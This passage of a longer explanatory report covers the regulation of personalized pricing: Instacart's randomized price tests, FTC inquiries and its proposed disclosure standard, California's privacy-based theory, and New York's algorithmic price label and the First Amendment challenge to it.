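Instacart ended all item price tests on December 22, admitting that they had "missed the mark for some customers". It promised that two families shopping at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. Instacart also told Consumer Reports that retailers and brands could keep testing promotions and discounts, so two families may still pay different amounts for the same cereal if only one gets a coupon.

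On January 8, 2026, New York's Attorney General demanded records from Instacart under the state's new law on price labels. The office asked for a description of every price experiment, including its dates, how the company selected and assigned customers, what it varied, whether it used customer data, and how the test changed what people paid. Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* (2026) reports that Instacart had until January 29 to answer.

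Instacart had posted a notice only on a page that shoppers reached through a fine-print link. The Attorney General's office doubted that this was clear and conspicuous, since the law requires the notice beside the price. Instacart said it was complying fully.

In March 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Instacart for documents showing whether the information behind its price differences was "reasonably explainable". In October the FTC required Instacart and eight other companies to answer questions for a market study, according to Faye James's *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (2026). The same month DoorDash offered $17 billion for Instacart. The deal needs regulators' approval and would close in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Fortune's *An advantage big enough to build a monopoly will not stay consumer-friendly* (2026). Law360's *Tech Prices,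 Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that antitrust observers expect the FTC's pricing inquiry to add to scrutiny of the deal.

### Whether the law covers a random price

New York's law may not apply to the tests in the study. None of the five stores was in New York, and the law took effect on November 10, 2025, two months after the tests. Instacart stopped testing item prices six weeks after that date. For any tests in New York during those six weeks, the Attorney General would have to show that the prices used personal data. According to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, her office described the covered practice as an algorithm using a consumer's behavior and other personal data to inform prices. That description does not cover prices assigned purely at random.

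Instacart's notice blurred this distinction. In the notice, quoted by Godoy (2026), Instacart said that prices or fees might vary because of randomized tests, that it used data such as the delivery address to calculate fees, and that it offered some personalized incentives. The fees and incentives do depend on personal data, but a shopper who read the state's required wording next to a randomly priced carton of eggs would wrongly conclude that Instacart had used their data to set the price.

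New York's law on personalized pricing could arguably cover price tests, because it defines personal data as anything that can be linked to a consumer or device. Subscription Insider points out that most testing systems use identifiers that fit this definition to keep each customer in the same group. Software might turn an account number into a scrambled number from 0 to 99, for example, and give everyone below 50 the lower price. The price then depends on the account number, though that number has no connection to the customer's habits or budget. Treating this as personalized pricing would stretch the law well beyond its apparent purpose.

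Other rules on personalized pricing also do not apply well to randomly assigned prices. A claim like Candelore's requires a price based on a personal trait, and China's antitrust guidelines allow random discounts. But a seller could not defend the price gap under a law that requires a cost justification, because two shoppers in a randomized test cost the same to serve.

Deception law may also apply. The FTC's point that shoppers expect one price for everyone applies to random tests as much as to personalized prices. The study also found possibly false discounts, a more familiar kind of deception. Everyone at the Seattle Safeway saw Premium saltine crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, depending on the shopper. At most one of those could have been the regular price for everyone. A claimed discount can be false whether or not the software used personal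 data.

### Proving that a price was random

Suppose the thermometer shop stops using its formula and tosses a coin for each shopper, charging $20 for heads and $26 for tails. The first shopper might still see $20 and the second $26. Their screenshots would be the same as before, so an outside audit could not distinguish the two systems from these two prices alone. But a truthful reason statement for the second shopper would now cite the coin toss instead of an estimate based on diaper orders. Feature attribution would have no inputs to divide the price among, because nothing about the shopper would have affected it.

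An outside auditor could run a better test by creating many new accounts with identical histories. If Instacart showed them different prices at the same time, their histories could not be the reason. The auditor could then give half the accounts a record of diaper orders and see whether their prices rose on average. This works only for data the auditor thinks to test, and building realistic histories takes time and money.

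The shop itself can test this much more easily. Suppose 50 of its 200 shoppers have ordered diapers. A fair coin would show about 25 of them the $26 price, while the old formula would show it to all 50. The chance that a fair coin would show it to all 50 is about one in a quadrillion. An investigator needs only the purchase records and an assignment log, which lists the price the software drew for each shopper.

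The log covers only the test itself and doesn't show why the shop chose to test $20 and $26. A shop can use the results of a random test to set personalized prices, as ZipRecruiter did, so a shop that can prove its test was random may still have to explain what it did with the results.

To defend a randomized price, a merchant must be able to produce the assignment log, the prices and odds it set for each group, and the software settings showing which data the random assignment used. If a vendor like Eversight ran the test, the merchant's contract must give it access to those records. The merchant also needs proof that any "original" price it showed was genuine.

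## What investigators ask companies to hand over

The Instacart researchers had to infer the company's pricing methods from screenshots. Government investigators can demand the company's records. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file written reports for a market study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC has used this power twice to study personalized pricing. In 2024 it questioned firms that sell pricing tools and advice, and in 2026 it questioned companies that charge consumers directly.

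### The 2024 orders to pricing vendors

In July 2024 the FTC ordered reports from eight firms that it said advertised the use of AI and customer data to target prices at individual consumers. The firms included Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, and the software companies Revionics and Bloomreach. All five commissioners voted for the orders, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, wrote in a separate statement that studies like this were "the sort of thing Congress has told us to do".

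Each firm had 45 days to answer the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024), and one of its officials had to swear to the answers. The FTC defined pricing to include coupons, discounts and special offers, so a vendor could not leave out a tool just because it never changed the listed price. The questions also covered software that only sorts people into groups or builds profiles of them.

The most detailed questions were about data. The FTC wanted a "complete data map" of every field that any model used. For each field, the vendor had to say who supplied it, whether the tool required it, how the tool handled missing values, whether anyone had altered the data, and how long the vendor kept it. Vendors also had to say what they paid for outside data and how they checked that consumers had agreed to its use.

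The question about missing values matters because the way software handles them can change a price. Suppose a third shopper visits the thermometer shop without an account, so the software has no order history. If it fills the gap with the average of its other two estimates, $28 and $40, it will set her ceiling at $34 and charge (34 + 12)/2 = $23. If it treats a missing history as a history without diapers, it will charge $20. A shopper who withheld her data could therefore pay $3 more or less depending on a default setting.

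The FTC also asked for technical documents showing how each tool arrived at prices for individual consumers, how the vendor tested its models and how often it retrained them. Vendors had to name their ten largest customers for each tool and hand over any studies of how the tools had affected those customers' prices, sales or revenue. Each vendor had 14 days to list the questions it could not fully answer and say who held the missing information.

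A vendor could have answered all of these requests without explaining any one shopper's price. A data map shows that the software could use diaper orders, but not how much they added to the $26 recommended for a thermometer. The vendor may not know the final price either. If its software recommends $26 and a store manager caps thermometers at $24, the store may have the only record of the change.

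### What the FTC published, and what it dropped

FTC staff released their first findings in January 2025, days before the chair, Lina Khan, left office. The vendors had worked with at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing retailers, according to the National Law Review. That figure does not show how many of those clients charged individuals different prices. The staff described data that included search queries, abandoned shopping carts, loyalty status, device details and the time of a visit, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

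Lindsay Owens, who runs Groundwork Collaborative, gave more details from the findings in her Senate testimony, *Your Data, Their Profit* (2026). Vendors could infer a shopper's emotional state or likely eligibility for food assistance. To sell the tools, they advertised revenue growth of 2% to 5% and margin increases of 1% to 4%.

The staff also described a hypothetical retailer that profiles a shopper as a new parent and shows her the more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. Each thermometer might cost the same for everyone, so comparing prices product by product would not reveal the practice. An investigator would need records of what the site showed each shopper and in what order.

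Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented from the release because they considered its conclusions premature, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Ferguson then became chair and closed the public comment period. Alvaro Bedoya, a Democratic commissioner, complained that Ferguson had shut out the American public, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). Ferguson also ended the study and said he would not publish the full findings, according to Smalley's *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (2026).

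### The 2026 orders to sellers

On October 28, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to send new orders to Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. It explained that it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the 2024 study, which questioned "middlemen".

The criticism is partly fair, because vendors do not always see the final prices their clients charge. But the FTC had asked the vendors for studies of how their tools affected clients' prices. Ferguson closed the inquiry without publishing the vendors' responses, so the public cannot judge how much information they contained.

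*FTC orders Uber, Walmart and others to explain prices and worker pay* (Richards, 2026) describes the new questions. The table compares them with those in the 2024 order.

| Subject | Asked of vendors in 2024 | Asked of sellers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Each tool's design, type of algorithm and uses | Any system that uses personal information to set or adjust prices, with each step it takes |
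| Data | Every field, its source and how long the vendor keeps it | The data each system uses, including anything the company infers |
| Staff decisions | No specific question | When employees step in and override the system |
| Tests | How the vendor tests and validates its models | Studies and A/B tests on prices and pay since January 2021 |
| Effects | Studies of clients' prices, sales and revenue | Costs and benefits for customers and workers |
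| Notices | Privacy notices, consent forms and terms of use | The exact wording of any notice that personal data affects prices |

An A/B test is a randomized test of two versions of something, such as a price. A request for information about these tests since 2021 should cover Instacart's grocery experiments, whether or not they used personal data.

The question about overrides covers something the 2024 order left out. An investigator who saw ZipRecruiter's model but not the $499 cap its managers set would badly misjudge what some customers paid.

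The FTC's definition of personal information includes a person's estimated willingness to pay. Under this definition, the thermometer shop's $40 estimate of the ceiling V is personal information, and so are the diaper orders behind it. The shop therefore can't argue that its pricing formula uses no personal information just because its only inputs are V and the unit cost.

The agency's press release described the target more narrowly, as prices that vary with loyalty program membership or with "analysis of personal data by superintelligence algorithms". Sellers can personalize prices with much simpler tools, as ZipRecruiter did. According to Richards, the questions apply to any system that uses personal information.

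The FTC also wants to know how delivery and ride-hailing apps decide what to offer each worker. It suspects that some use a driver's phone activity or record of accepting offers. The apps must show how much of each customer's payment goes to the worker and how much the app keeps. An app that estimates both the most a rider will pay and the least a driver will accept could profit from both estimates on the same trip.

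Each company has 45 days to reply, so a company that received its order on the day of the announcement must answer by December 12. The FTC has not accused any of them of breaking the law. It plans to report its findings only in aggregate or anonymous form, so shoppers will not learn from this study why they paid a particular price.

### How Delta could prove a negative

Delta's case shows how hard it can be to prove that personal data played no part in a price. In 2025, several Democratic senators raised concerns about Delta's use of AI to set fares. The airline replied with a statement from Peter Carter, then its chief external affairs officer, and reissued it after the FTC's order. According to Wenk's *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* (2026), Carter said that Delta had never used, was not testing and did not plan to use any fare product that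 "targets customers with individualized offers based on personal data".

Delta's denial is consistent with using AI to set fares, because dynamic pricing needs no data about the individual traveler. The question is which records would convince someone who doubts the denial.

The most direct evidence would be a log of what the airline's website sends to its pricing software when a customer searches. If each request contains only the route, date, cabin and number of unsold seats, the software has no personal data to use, however complicated the model is. An investigator would have to check the requests for less obvious clues about the customer, such as the type of phone or the referring site. If an outside vendor runs the software, the investigator would also need to know whether the vendor adds its own data after the request arrives.

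Delta could also rerun old fare quotes. If it had saved the inputs and software version for each of 10,000 randomly chosen quotes, an investigator could remove the customer's details, run the software again and compare the fares. If none changed, the investigator could be 95% confident that those details had affected fewer than about 3 in 10,000 quotes. For the thermometer shop, a single rerun would be enough to show an effect, because the second shopper's price would fall from $26 to $20 without the diaper orders.

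Rerunning quotes tests only the step that sets the fare. An airline could quote everyone the same fare and then email a discount to selected customers. The investigator would also need coupon and promotion records, and an explanation whenever two customers paid different amounts for the same kind of seat at the same moment.

Carter's denial also covers Delta's past practices and future plans. The FTC has asked for internal documents dating back to January 2023 and price tests back to January 2021, so the replies cannot fully establish what Delta has "ever used". They could contradict the claim about its plans if an internal presentation proposed personalized fares.

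Even a result that shows no individualized pricing might miss one use of personal data. A model can be trained on millions of individual customers' purchases and then quote fares without identifying the shopper. Carter's statement would still be true, since nobody would receive an individualized offer, but Delta would have used personal data to build the system.

Other companies' denials vary in scope. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, wrote in September that a customer's income, shopping history, urgency or estimated willingness to pay "won't change the price". That rules out personalized discounts as well as increases. Target denies only that it uses personal information "to raise prices for guests" based on their identity, home address or time of shopping. A shop that listed a thermometer at $26 and sent a $6 coupon to selected customers could make the same denial. To test Target's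 claim, an investigator would first have to establish the baseline price.

Delta, JetBlue and Instacart told Reuters they do not personalize prices, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (2026). Instacart also said it pays its shoppers based on features of the job, such as distance and the number of items. The FTC's questions about inputs would let it check these claims.

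### California's theory about the purpose of data

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a separate inquiry on January 27, 2026. His office wrote to businesses with a large online presence in retail, groceries and hotels. Paul Weiss reports that Bonta's office asked how each company uses shopping and browsing history, location and demographic data to set prices. The office also asked about price experiments, disclosures and measures to comply with the law.

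The inquiry relies on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which limits a business's use of personal information to purposes consistent with what consumers reasonably expect. A parent who orders diapers expects the shop to use that order to deliver them, handle returns, and perhaps suggest baby wipes, but few parents would expect the shop to use it to raise the price of a thermometer.

On this theory, the state would have to show that the shop used the diaper orders in a way the parent had no reason to expect, but not that $26 was too much or that she belonged to a protected group. Using customers' purchases to train a pricing model might also be open to challenge, even if the model had no information about who was requesting a price. Under the FTC's 2026 proposal, the question is instead whether shoppers expect the price itself to vary with their data.

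Paul Weiss suggests that disclosing a practice may help bring it within customers' expectations. If so, a seller could largely avoid the problem by giving notice, and the dispute would be about how prominent the notice must be. A sentence deep in a privacy policy is unlikely to change what a parent expects when she orders diapers. Bonta has said only that such pricing "may violate California law" when companies do not disclose it properly or go beyond reasonable expectations.

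### What Congress and private plaintiffs can see

The House Oversight Committee also wrote to Instacart and travel companies in March, and in September it asked the FTC for a staff briefing on the agency's proposal. At the August 4 hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, Owens argued for banning personalized pricing outright. She cited a May 2026 poll by her organization and Data for Progress in which more than three-quarters of Americans supported a ban.

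Much of her evidence was price gaps that outsiders had noticed. A New York hotel room cost more than $800 a night for someone browsing from San Francisco and $318 for someone in Kansas City. Lowe's had charged $449 for a refrigerator in Chicago and Los Angeles and $50 more in other cities, according to a 2012 Wall Street Journal report. The hotel gap is hard to explain without the shopper's location, but the refrigerator's price might have reflected delivery costs or local competition. Owens also cited the travel site Orbitz, which showed Mac users different and often more expensive hotels. Showing people different hotels is closer to the staff's thermometer example than to charging two people different prices for the same room.

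Customers who sue have much less access to a company's records than the FTC does. In a US civil case, plaintiffs usually have to describe a plausible violation before they can demand the defendant's documents. Candelore could do this because Tinder charged by age and an executive had explained why to a reporter. A parent with two screenshots showing different prices for the same thermometer could not tell whether the shop had used her data or varied the price at random.

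A class action over personalized prices would also be harder to run than Candelore's. His lawyers could calculate each subscriber's overpayment because one rule applied to everybody over a certain age. A model with 133 variables has no such dividing line. A class of everyone who received a personalized price would also include many people who had lost nothing. Dubé and Misra estimate that this would be true of most ZipRecruiter customers. Lawyers would need the company's model to work out who had been harmed. A claim about how the company used the data might avoid this problem if the law set a fixed sum for each violation, because lawyers would not have to calculate overpayments.

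A merchant facing these inquiries needs a list of every data field its pricing system uses, with the source of each field and what customers were told about its purpose. It also needs records of price tests and staff overrides. To show that a past price did not depend on personal data, it must have kept the inputs and the software version used to set it, so that someone else can recalculate the price.

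## The FTC's proposed disclosure standard

On August 19, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy under which sellers would tell shoppers about a personalized price before they buy. Investigators, by contrast, usually see a company's pricing records long after customers have paid.

In an enforcement policy statement, an agency explains how it interprets existing law and which cases it plans to bring. A final version would guide the FTC's investigations and enforcement priorities, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026). It would not have the force of a regulation. The FTC acknowledges that in any lawsuit it would still have to prove that the seller broke an existing law. That law would usually be Section 5, so the proposal depends on arguing that an undisclosed personalized price is deceptive or unfair.

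### The deception test

A practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. A seller can mislead people by leaving something out as well as by saying something false.

A shop that advertised "one low price for everyone" while personalizing that price would clearly fail this test. The FTC argues that a shop can also fail it by not disclosing the personalization, because shoppers reasonably assume that everyone is offered the listed price. The agency considers the omission material because shoppers who knew the price was personalized could open a private browsing window, hide their location with a virtual private network, go to another store or buy nothing.

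This argument covers only markets where people expect uniform prices. The FTC accepts that insurers and lenders price by individual risk, and that ride fares rise when a neighborhood runs short of drivers. It cites no survey of what shoppers expect elsewhere. It seems safe to assume that they expect a uniform price for supermarket milk. It is harder to say what they expect of hotels, the subject of one of the FTC's examples, because travelers already know that room rates change constantly.

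A seller can also disclose that a price is personalized and still mislead customers about the reason. The FTC describes shoppers who think they are getting a discount for past purchases when the seller has raised the price based on their disposable income. The law firm InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) treats a "reward" that doesn't lower the price as the clearest deception claim. Such a case would not depend on shoppers' general expectations about prices, because the seller would have created the false belief itself.

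### The unfairness test

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC counts the higher price as the injury. Shoppers cannot avoid it if the seller hides the personalization, and they cannot correct wrong information they don't know the seller is using. The FTC adds that sellers could provide any benefits of personalized pricing without concealing it.

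The size of the injury depends on the baseline price, which the FTC does not define. For the parent who pays $26, the injury is $6 if the baseline is the other shopper's price, but $3.53 if it is the shop's best single price.

The FTC concedes that it cannot ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, but in a footnote it leaves open "whether some personalized pricing practices are unfair even when fully disclosed". A shop that gives truthful and complete notice therefore has a strong defense against a deception claim, but the FTC could still call the price unfair.

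### What a seller would have to disclose

Where shoppers expect uniform prices, the FTC wants sellers to disclose clearly and conspicuously that they personalized the price, on what basis, and with which types of data.

According to the FTC, telling customers only that a price is "specially selected" would probably mislead them because it leaves out important information. The FTC cites a 1937 Supreme Court case about booksellers who falsely told customers they had been "specially selected" to receive free books. A notice would probably be enough if it explained that the price is based on the customer's estimated willingness to pay, and that the estimate comes from previous purchases from the same retailer through the same account, as long as the notice is "accurate and complete".

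The table applies this standard to four possible notices beside the $26 thermometer.

| Wording of the notice | Fact of personalization | Basis | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price specially selected for you. | Only hinted at | Missing | Missing |
| Your loyalty reward price. | Only hinted at | False | Missing |
| An algorithm set this price using your personal data. | Given | Missing | Missing |
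| We personalized this price. We estimated how much you would be willing to pay from past orders on this account, including newborn diapers. | Given | Given | Given |

Probably only the last notice would pass. The third would probably fail even though it is true and resembles the label New York requires, so a shop could comply with New York's law and still fall short of the FTC's standard.

The last notice is also more specific than the FTC's own example, which refers only to previous purchases. Someone who once ordered diapers as a gift might not question a notice about "past orders", but if it mentioned newborn diapers, she would see that the shop had mistaken her for a parent. The FTC says that a good notice should help customers spot incorrect information, and it cites the notices in which lenders must state the specific basis for a decision. However, the FTC's sample wording doesn't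 require that much detail. A cautious seller would name the purchases that affected the price, if it could identify them.

### What the seller must know about its model

To write the last notice truthfully, the shop must know that its software estimates willingness to pay. Software using the thermometer formula does this, because the price depends on the estimated ceiling V. Other pricing software may learn from past sales which price earns the most from each kind of customer, without estimating a ceiling. A shop using such software would have to describe the basis differently, perhaps as "the price we expect to earn us the most from customers like you".

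The shop also needs a complete list of the data that affected the price. Suppose its software vendor had added an income estimate from a data broker, which raised V from $38 to $40. The formula would then give a price of $26, with the income estimate accounting for $1 of the $6 gap and the diaper orders for the other $5. A notice that mentioned only past orders would be accurate but incomplete. The parent could delete her order history and still pay more than someone with a low income estimate.

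A single notice might not work for every customer. The shopper who paid $20 got that price because she arrived from a price-comparison site, so it would be false to tell her that it was based on past orders. The shop could instead show everyone a list of all the data its system might use, but neither shopper would learn which data had affected her price. The FTC does not say whether a general list would be enough.

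The proposed standard also does not specify whether a notice must mention other customers' data. The software learned from other people's purchases that diaper buyers will pay more for a thermometer, but the FTC's example of an acceptable notice mentions only data about the customer reading it.

The FTC treats data use as a separate issue. A business may violate Section 5 if it uses personal data for pricing without adequate disclosure or consent, or buys data without checking that consumers agreed to this use. So the thermometer shop would need evidence of consent for the broker's income estimate. InfoLawGroup advises sellers to check the consent behind each input. *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me* (2026), from another law firm, Steptoe, recommends tracing how personal data affects each price or offer and separating personalized pricing from ordinary dynamic pricing.

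### Milk, missing apps and medical emergencies

The FTC gives seven examples of personalized prices that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure. All seven involve a higher price. The agency offers them "for discussion purposes only", so they are not rulings.

In one of the FTC's examples, a grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because data shows that several children live in the household. The FTC assumes the grocer knows about the children. A machine-learning model might have no record of them and predict that people who order lunchbox snacks and a lot of milk will pay more. The grocer could then truthfully disclose that it used past orders. It would have to compare the prices it offered to households with and without children to find out whether its software was in effect charging families more. The FTC does not say whether a seller must look for such patterns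 before it describes the basis for a price.

Another example is a ride-hailing company that charges a user more because the user's phone has no competitor's app, from which the company infers that the user is unlikely to compare prices. A notice could work very well here, because the rider could install a rival app and check its fare. If many riders installed one just to get a lower price, the company could no longer infer much from a missing app and would have less reason to use that information. The company would also have to justify how it learned which apps were on the phone.

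A notice would help much less in the FTC's medical example, in which a ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because data suggests that the passenger has a life-threatening emergency. A passenger who reads an accurate notice still has to get to the hospital and may have no time to compare fares. The price could be unfair even with full disclosure, since the passenger cannot reasonably avoid it. A hotel that charges more to someone traveling to a funeral presents a similar problem, though a mourner usually has time to look at other hotels.

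### Objections from sellers

Advertising industry groups told the FTC that the proposal "will create confusion and uncertainty", according to MediaPost's *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says* (2026). Daniel Gilman, a former FTC staff member now at the International Center for Law & Economics, gives detailed reasons for a similar view in *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026). He asks how many consumers must expect uniform prices before the duty applies, and what happens as those expectations change. He also asks how much detail a grocery store sign must contain and how much the seller is likely to know, and he doubts that a cashier knows every input to the store's prices.

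The FTC's sample notice partly answers the question about detail. It is one sentence long and does not describe an algorithm, so a grocer would not have to explain how its pricing software works. The question about expectations is harder. If enough sellers disclose that they personalize prices, shoppers may stop assuming that everyone pays the same, which would weaken the FTC's argument for requiring a notice. A store can learn what data its software uses by requiring the vendor to list the inputs, though a small shop may have little power to negotiate such a contract.

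It is unclear which loyalty discounts require disclosure. Gilman's local grocer, Harris Teeter, knows his age and address and gives older customers 5% off on Thursdays. Gilman asks whether the store must disclose more about that discount. It probably doesn't have to, because customers already know who gets the discount and why. The case for disclosure is stronger when a store uses software to decide which members receive a coupon, because members can't see the rule.

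The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) that the unfairness theory might reach loyalty programs that steer members toward more expensive purchases, even if the store discloses every offer. The FTC does not discuss such programs, but NACS (2026), the convenience store trade association, said the issue posed risks to loyalty programs and discounts. In an earlier FTC inquiry into food delivery fees, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a broad disclosure rule could discourage companies from offering lower prices, according to MediaPost's *State AGs Cracking Down On Customized Pricing*.

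Gilman also finds no support in the cited research for the FTC's claim that more sophisticated personalization makes consumers less likely to benefit. He is right that the studies do not establish a general trend, since Dubé and Misra's results are mixed. This weakens an unfairness claim, which requires the FTC to weigh injury against benefits. It matters less for a deception claim, because a seller can mislead a customer about a price even if most customers gain from personalized pricing.

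Gilman's other economic objection is that disclosure can change how people shop and so reduce the benefits of personalized pricing. In the thermometer shop example, if parents read the notice and log out before buying, the shop can no longer tell them apart from other shoppers, and its best response is to charge everyone $22.47. Parents then save $3.53, but shoppers from the price-comparison site pay $2.47 more than before. In this case, the FTC is wrong that sellers could provide all the same benefits without concealment.

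This objection conflicts with another of Gilman's arguments, that the omission may not be material because shoppers see the price before they pay and can compare it with other stores' prices on their phones. If a notice would send parents looking for a way around the price, it affects their decisions, which is what "material" means. The FTC cites supporting research by Priester and colleagues (2020), who found that people consider prices based on individual data less fair than prices for broader groups of customers. That result does not show how many people would leave a shop after reading a notice.

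### Objections from consumer groups

Consumer groups mostly welcomed the proposal but wanted the FTC to do more. Consumer Reports said shoppers need to know whether a personalized price is higher or lower than the original or average price. The FTC's sample notice leaves this out. A parent could read it beside the $26 price and reasonably conclude that the shop was offering her a discount, which is close to the misunderstanding the FTC describes as deceptive. To prevent this, the shop could add "Other customers may see a lower price". Unlike a statement of how much more she was paying, this wouldn't require the shop to calculate a baseline price.

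Consumer Reports also argued that shoppers shouldn't have to read a notice on every item to avoid a higher price, and called for a ban. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recommends limiting harmful uses of data and giving consumers control over how sellers use their information to set prices (*5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, 2026).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and four other groups argued that personalized pricing meets every part of the unfairness test. They wrote that disclosure "does not lower the price charged, does not return the data collected" and gives people no realistic way to act on it. They asked the FTC to withdraw its concession about its authority and to consider a ban under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which lets the agency write binding rules against unfair or deceptive practices.

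A complete ban would be hard to justify under the unfairness test, because personalized pricing lowers some people's prices. In the Prague ride-hailing simulations, most riders gained. The FTC would have to show, market by market, that the injury to the others outweighed those gains. A narrower rule against raising fares in medical emergencies would be much easier to defend, and it would be consistent with the concession, which concerns only a ban in all circumstances. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) describes a coalition comment that uses the FTC's medical example to argue that disclosure is sometimes not enough.

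### Still a proposal

The FTC originally set a September 18 deadline for comments. NACS and other associations asked for 60 more days, and the FTC extended the deadline by seven. The timeline in Truth in Advertising's *FTC Algorithmic Pricing Comments* (2026) ends with the coalition's comment of September 25 and lists no final version. Sellers still cannot safely ignore the proposal because, as Crowell & Moring point out, the FTC can already sue under Section 5 without finalizing it.

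A merchant facing such a case must be able to produce the notice as the customer saw it, including its position on the page. It also needs a list of every type of data that affected the price, including data its vendor added, and evidence that the software set the price on the basis disclosed in the notice. For each type of data, the merchant needs to show what customers were told about the use of that data in pricing and whether they agreed.

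## New York's price label and the free speech challenges

New York already requires a price notice, though a much shorter one than the FTC has proposed. Under section 349-a of the state's General Business Law, a seller that uses an algorithm to personalize a price must put this sentence beside it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The law's effective date was July 8, 2025, but retailers sued six days earlier, and Attorney General Letitia James agreed not to enforce it until 30 days after a judge ruled. In practice, it took effect on November 10.

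### Which prices need the label

The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) reprints the statute, which defines an algorithm as any automated computing process that follows a set of rules. This includes software that doesn't use machine learning, so a shop that programs its website to charge diaper buyers $26 and everyone else $20 needs the label, as does a shop with a demand model.

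The label is required only when a price is set using data "specific to such consumer". A shop that trained its software on past orders but then charged everyone the same price would probably not have to show it. The law covers only people buying for personal, family or household use, so ZipRecruiter's small employers would not have seen the label.

The sentence must appear on or near the price, at the same time as the price, in lettering that an average consumer can easily see and understand. The federation, which represents retailers, complains that they must therefore repeat it in search results, product suggestions, shopping carts and advertisements on other websites. Proskauer reports that customers may already have noticed the sentence in food delivery apps.

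Insurers are exempt, as are financial institutions covered by certain federal or state rules. A company can also offer an existing subscriber less than the contract price without a label. Ride-hailing apps may use a passenger's location without one, but only to calculate a fare from mileage and trip time. An app that charged more because the passenger's phone had no rival app would need the label.

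Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and she must first send the seller a letter that identifies the violation and sets a deadline for fixing it. A seller that adds the label by the deadline owes nothing. Otherwise, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, without proving that anyone lost money. The statute does not explain how to count violations. If each shopper who saw an unlabeled price counted as a separate violation, a seller with 10,000 such shoppers could be fined up to $10 million.

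When the law came into force, James asked New Yorkers to report companies that left the label off, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). This is difficult for shoppers because an unlabeled personalized price looks like any other price. Her office can demand records, as it did from Instacart.

### The same sentence for both shoppers

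In the thermometer shop, both shoppers see the same label, one beside $20 and the other beside $26. Neither learns which data the software used or that it estimated what she would pay. The parent cannot tell that she is paying more. The label might still prompt her to check another store, but if the shop personalizes every price, the label doesn't help her choose among the shop's products.

Coupons make this worse. Suppose the shop lists the thermometer at $26 for everyone and its software emails a $6 coupon to the shopper who came from the price-comparison site. Her $20 price clearly depends on her data. The parent pays the list price, and the shop could argue that no algorithm used the parent's data to set it, even though the software withheld a coupon based on the parent's orders. If a court agreed, the shop would have to show the label only to the shopper who got the coupon.

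The federation suggested a narrower law that would require a label only when a seller uses certain kinds of data to raise a price. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) responds with the example of eggs that Instacart shoppers saw at five different prices, and asks which of those shoppers would get the label. This is a good answer because the narrower law would also have to set a baseline price to determine whether a price had been raised. But the eggs are an awkward example for the state because Instacart says it assigned those prices at random, so they may not have needed a label.

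### Two tests for commercial speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. The federation argued that the label forces retailers to mislead and alarm their own customers. Its members include Grill Sergeant, which sells grilling tools, and 3 Moms Organics, which sells bug spray. Both told the court that they do not use customer data to raise prices. The federation said a more typical use is to offer a discount on shoes that a customer has left in an online cart. It argued that putting the label beside that discount would suggest that the store had exploited sensitive information or charged the customer extra.

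Courts give advertising and other commercial speech less protection than political speech. The level of protection depends on whether a law restricts what a business can say or requires it to disclose a fact.

| | Required factual label | Restriction on commercial speech |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the test | *Zauderer* review | Intermediate scrutiny |
| The state's goal | A legitimate interest, such as informing buyers | A substantial interest |
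| Link between the law and the goal | Reasonable | Direct |
| Limit on the law | Not unjustified or unduly burdensome | No more extensive than necessary, with a reasonable fit |

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. They could still owe court costs, and many readers would not have known the difference. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to mention the costs. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it gives customers useful information, so a seller has little constitutional interest in leaving a fact out.

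The lenient test applies only if the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial and concerns the seller's own goods or services.

### Judge Rakoff's ruling

Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, applied the *Zauderer* test and dismissed the retailers' suit on October 8, 2025. He found the label factual because a seller has to show it only when it is true. The federation had conceded that its members set prices with algorithms that analyze customer data.

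The federation argued that a statement can be literally true and still misleading. It relied on a 2023 case in which a federal appeals court blocked a California warning that the weedkiller glyphosate was "known" to cause cancer. California required the warning because one working group had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, though most of the evidence suggested otherwise. "Known" had a legal meaning that ordinary readers would not guess. Rakoff found no comparable word in New York's label. The federation objected to the label's overall impression, and he called its predictions about how consumers would react "entirely speculative".

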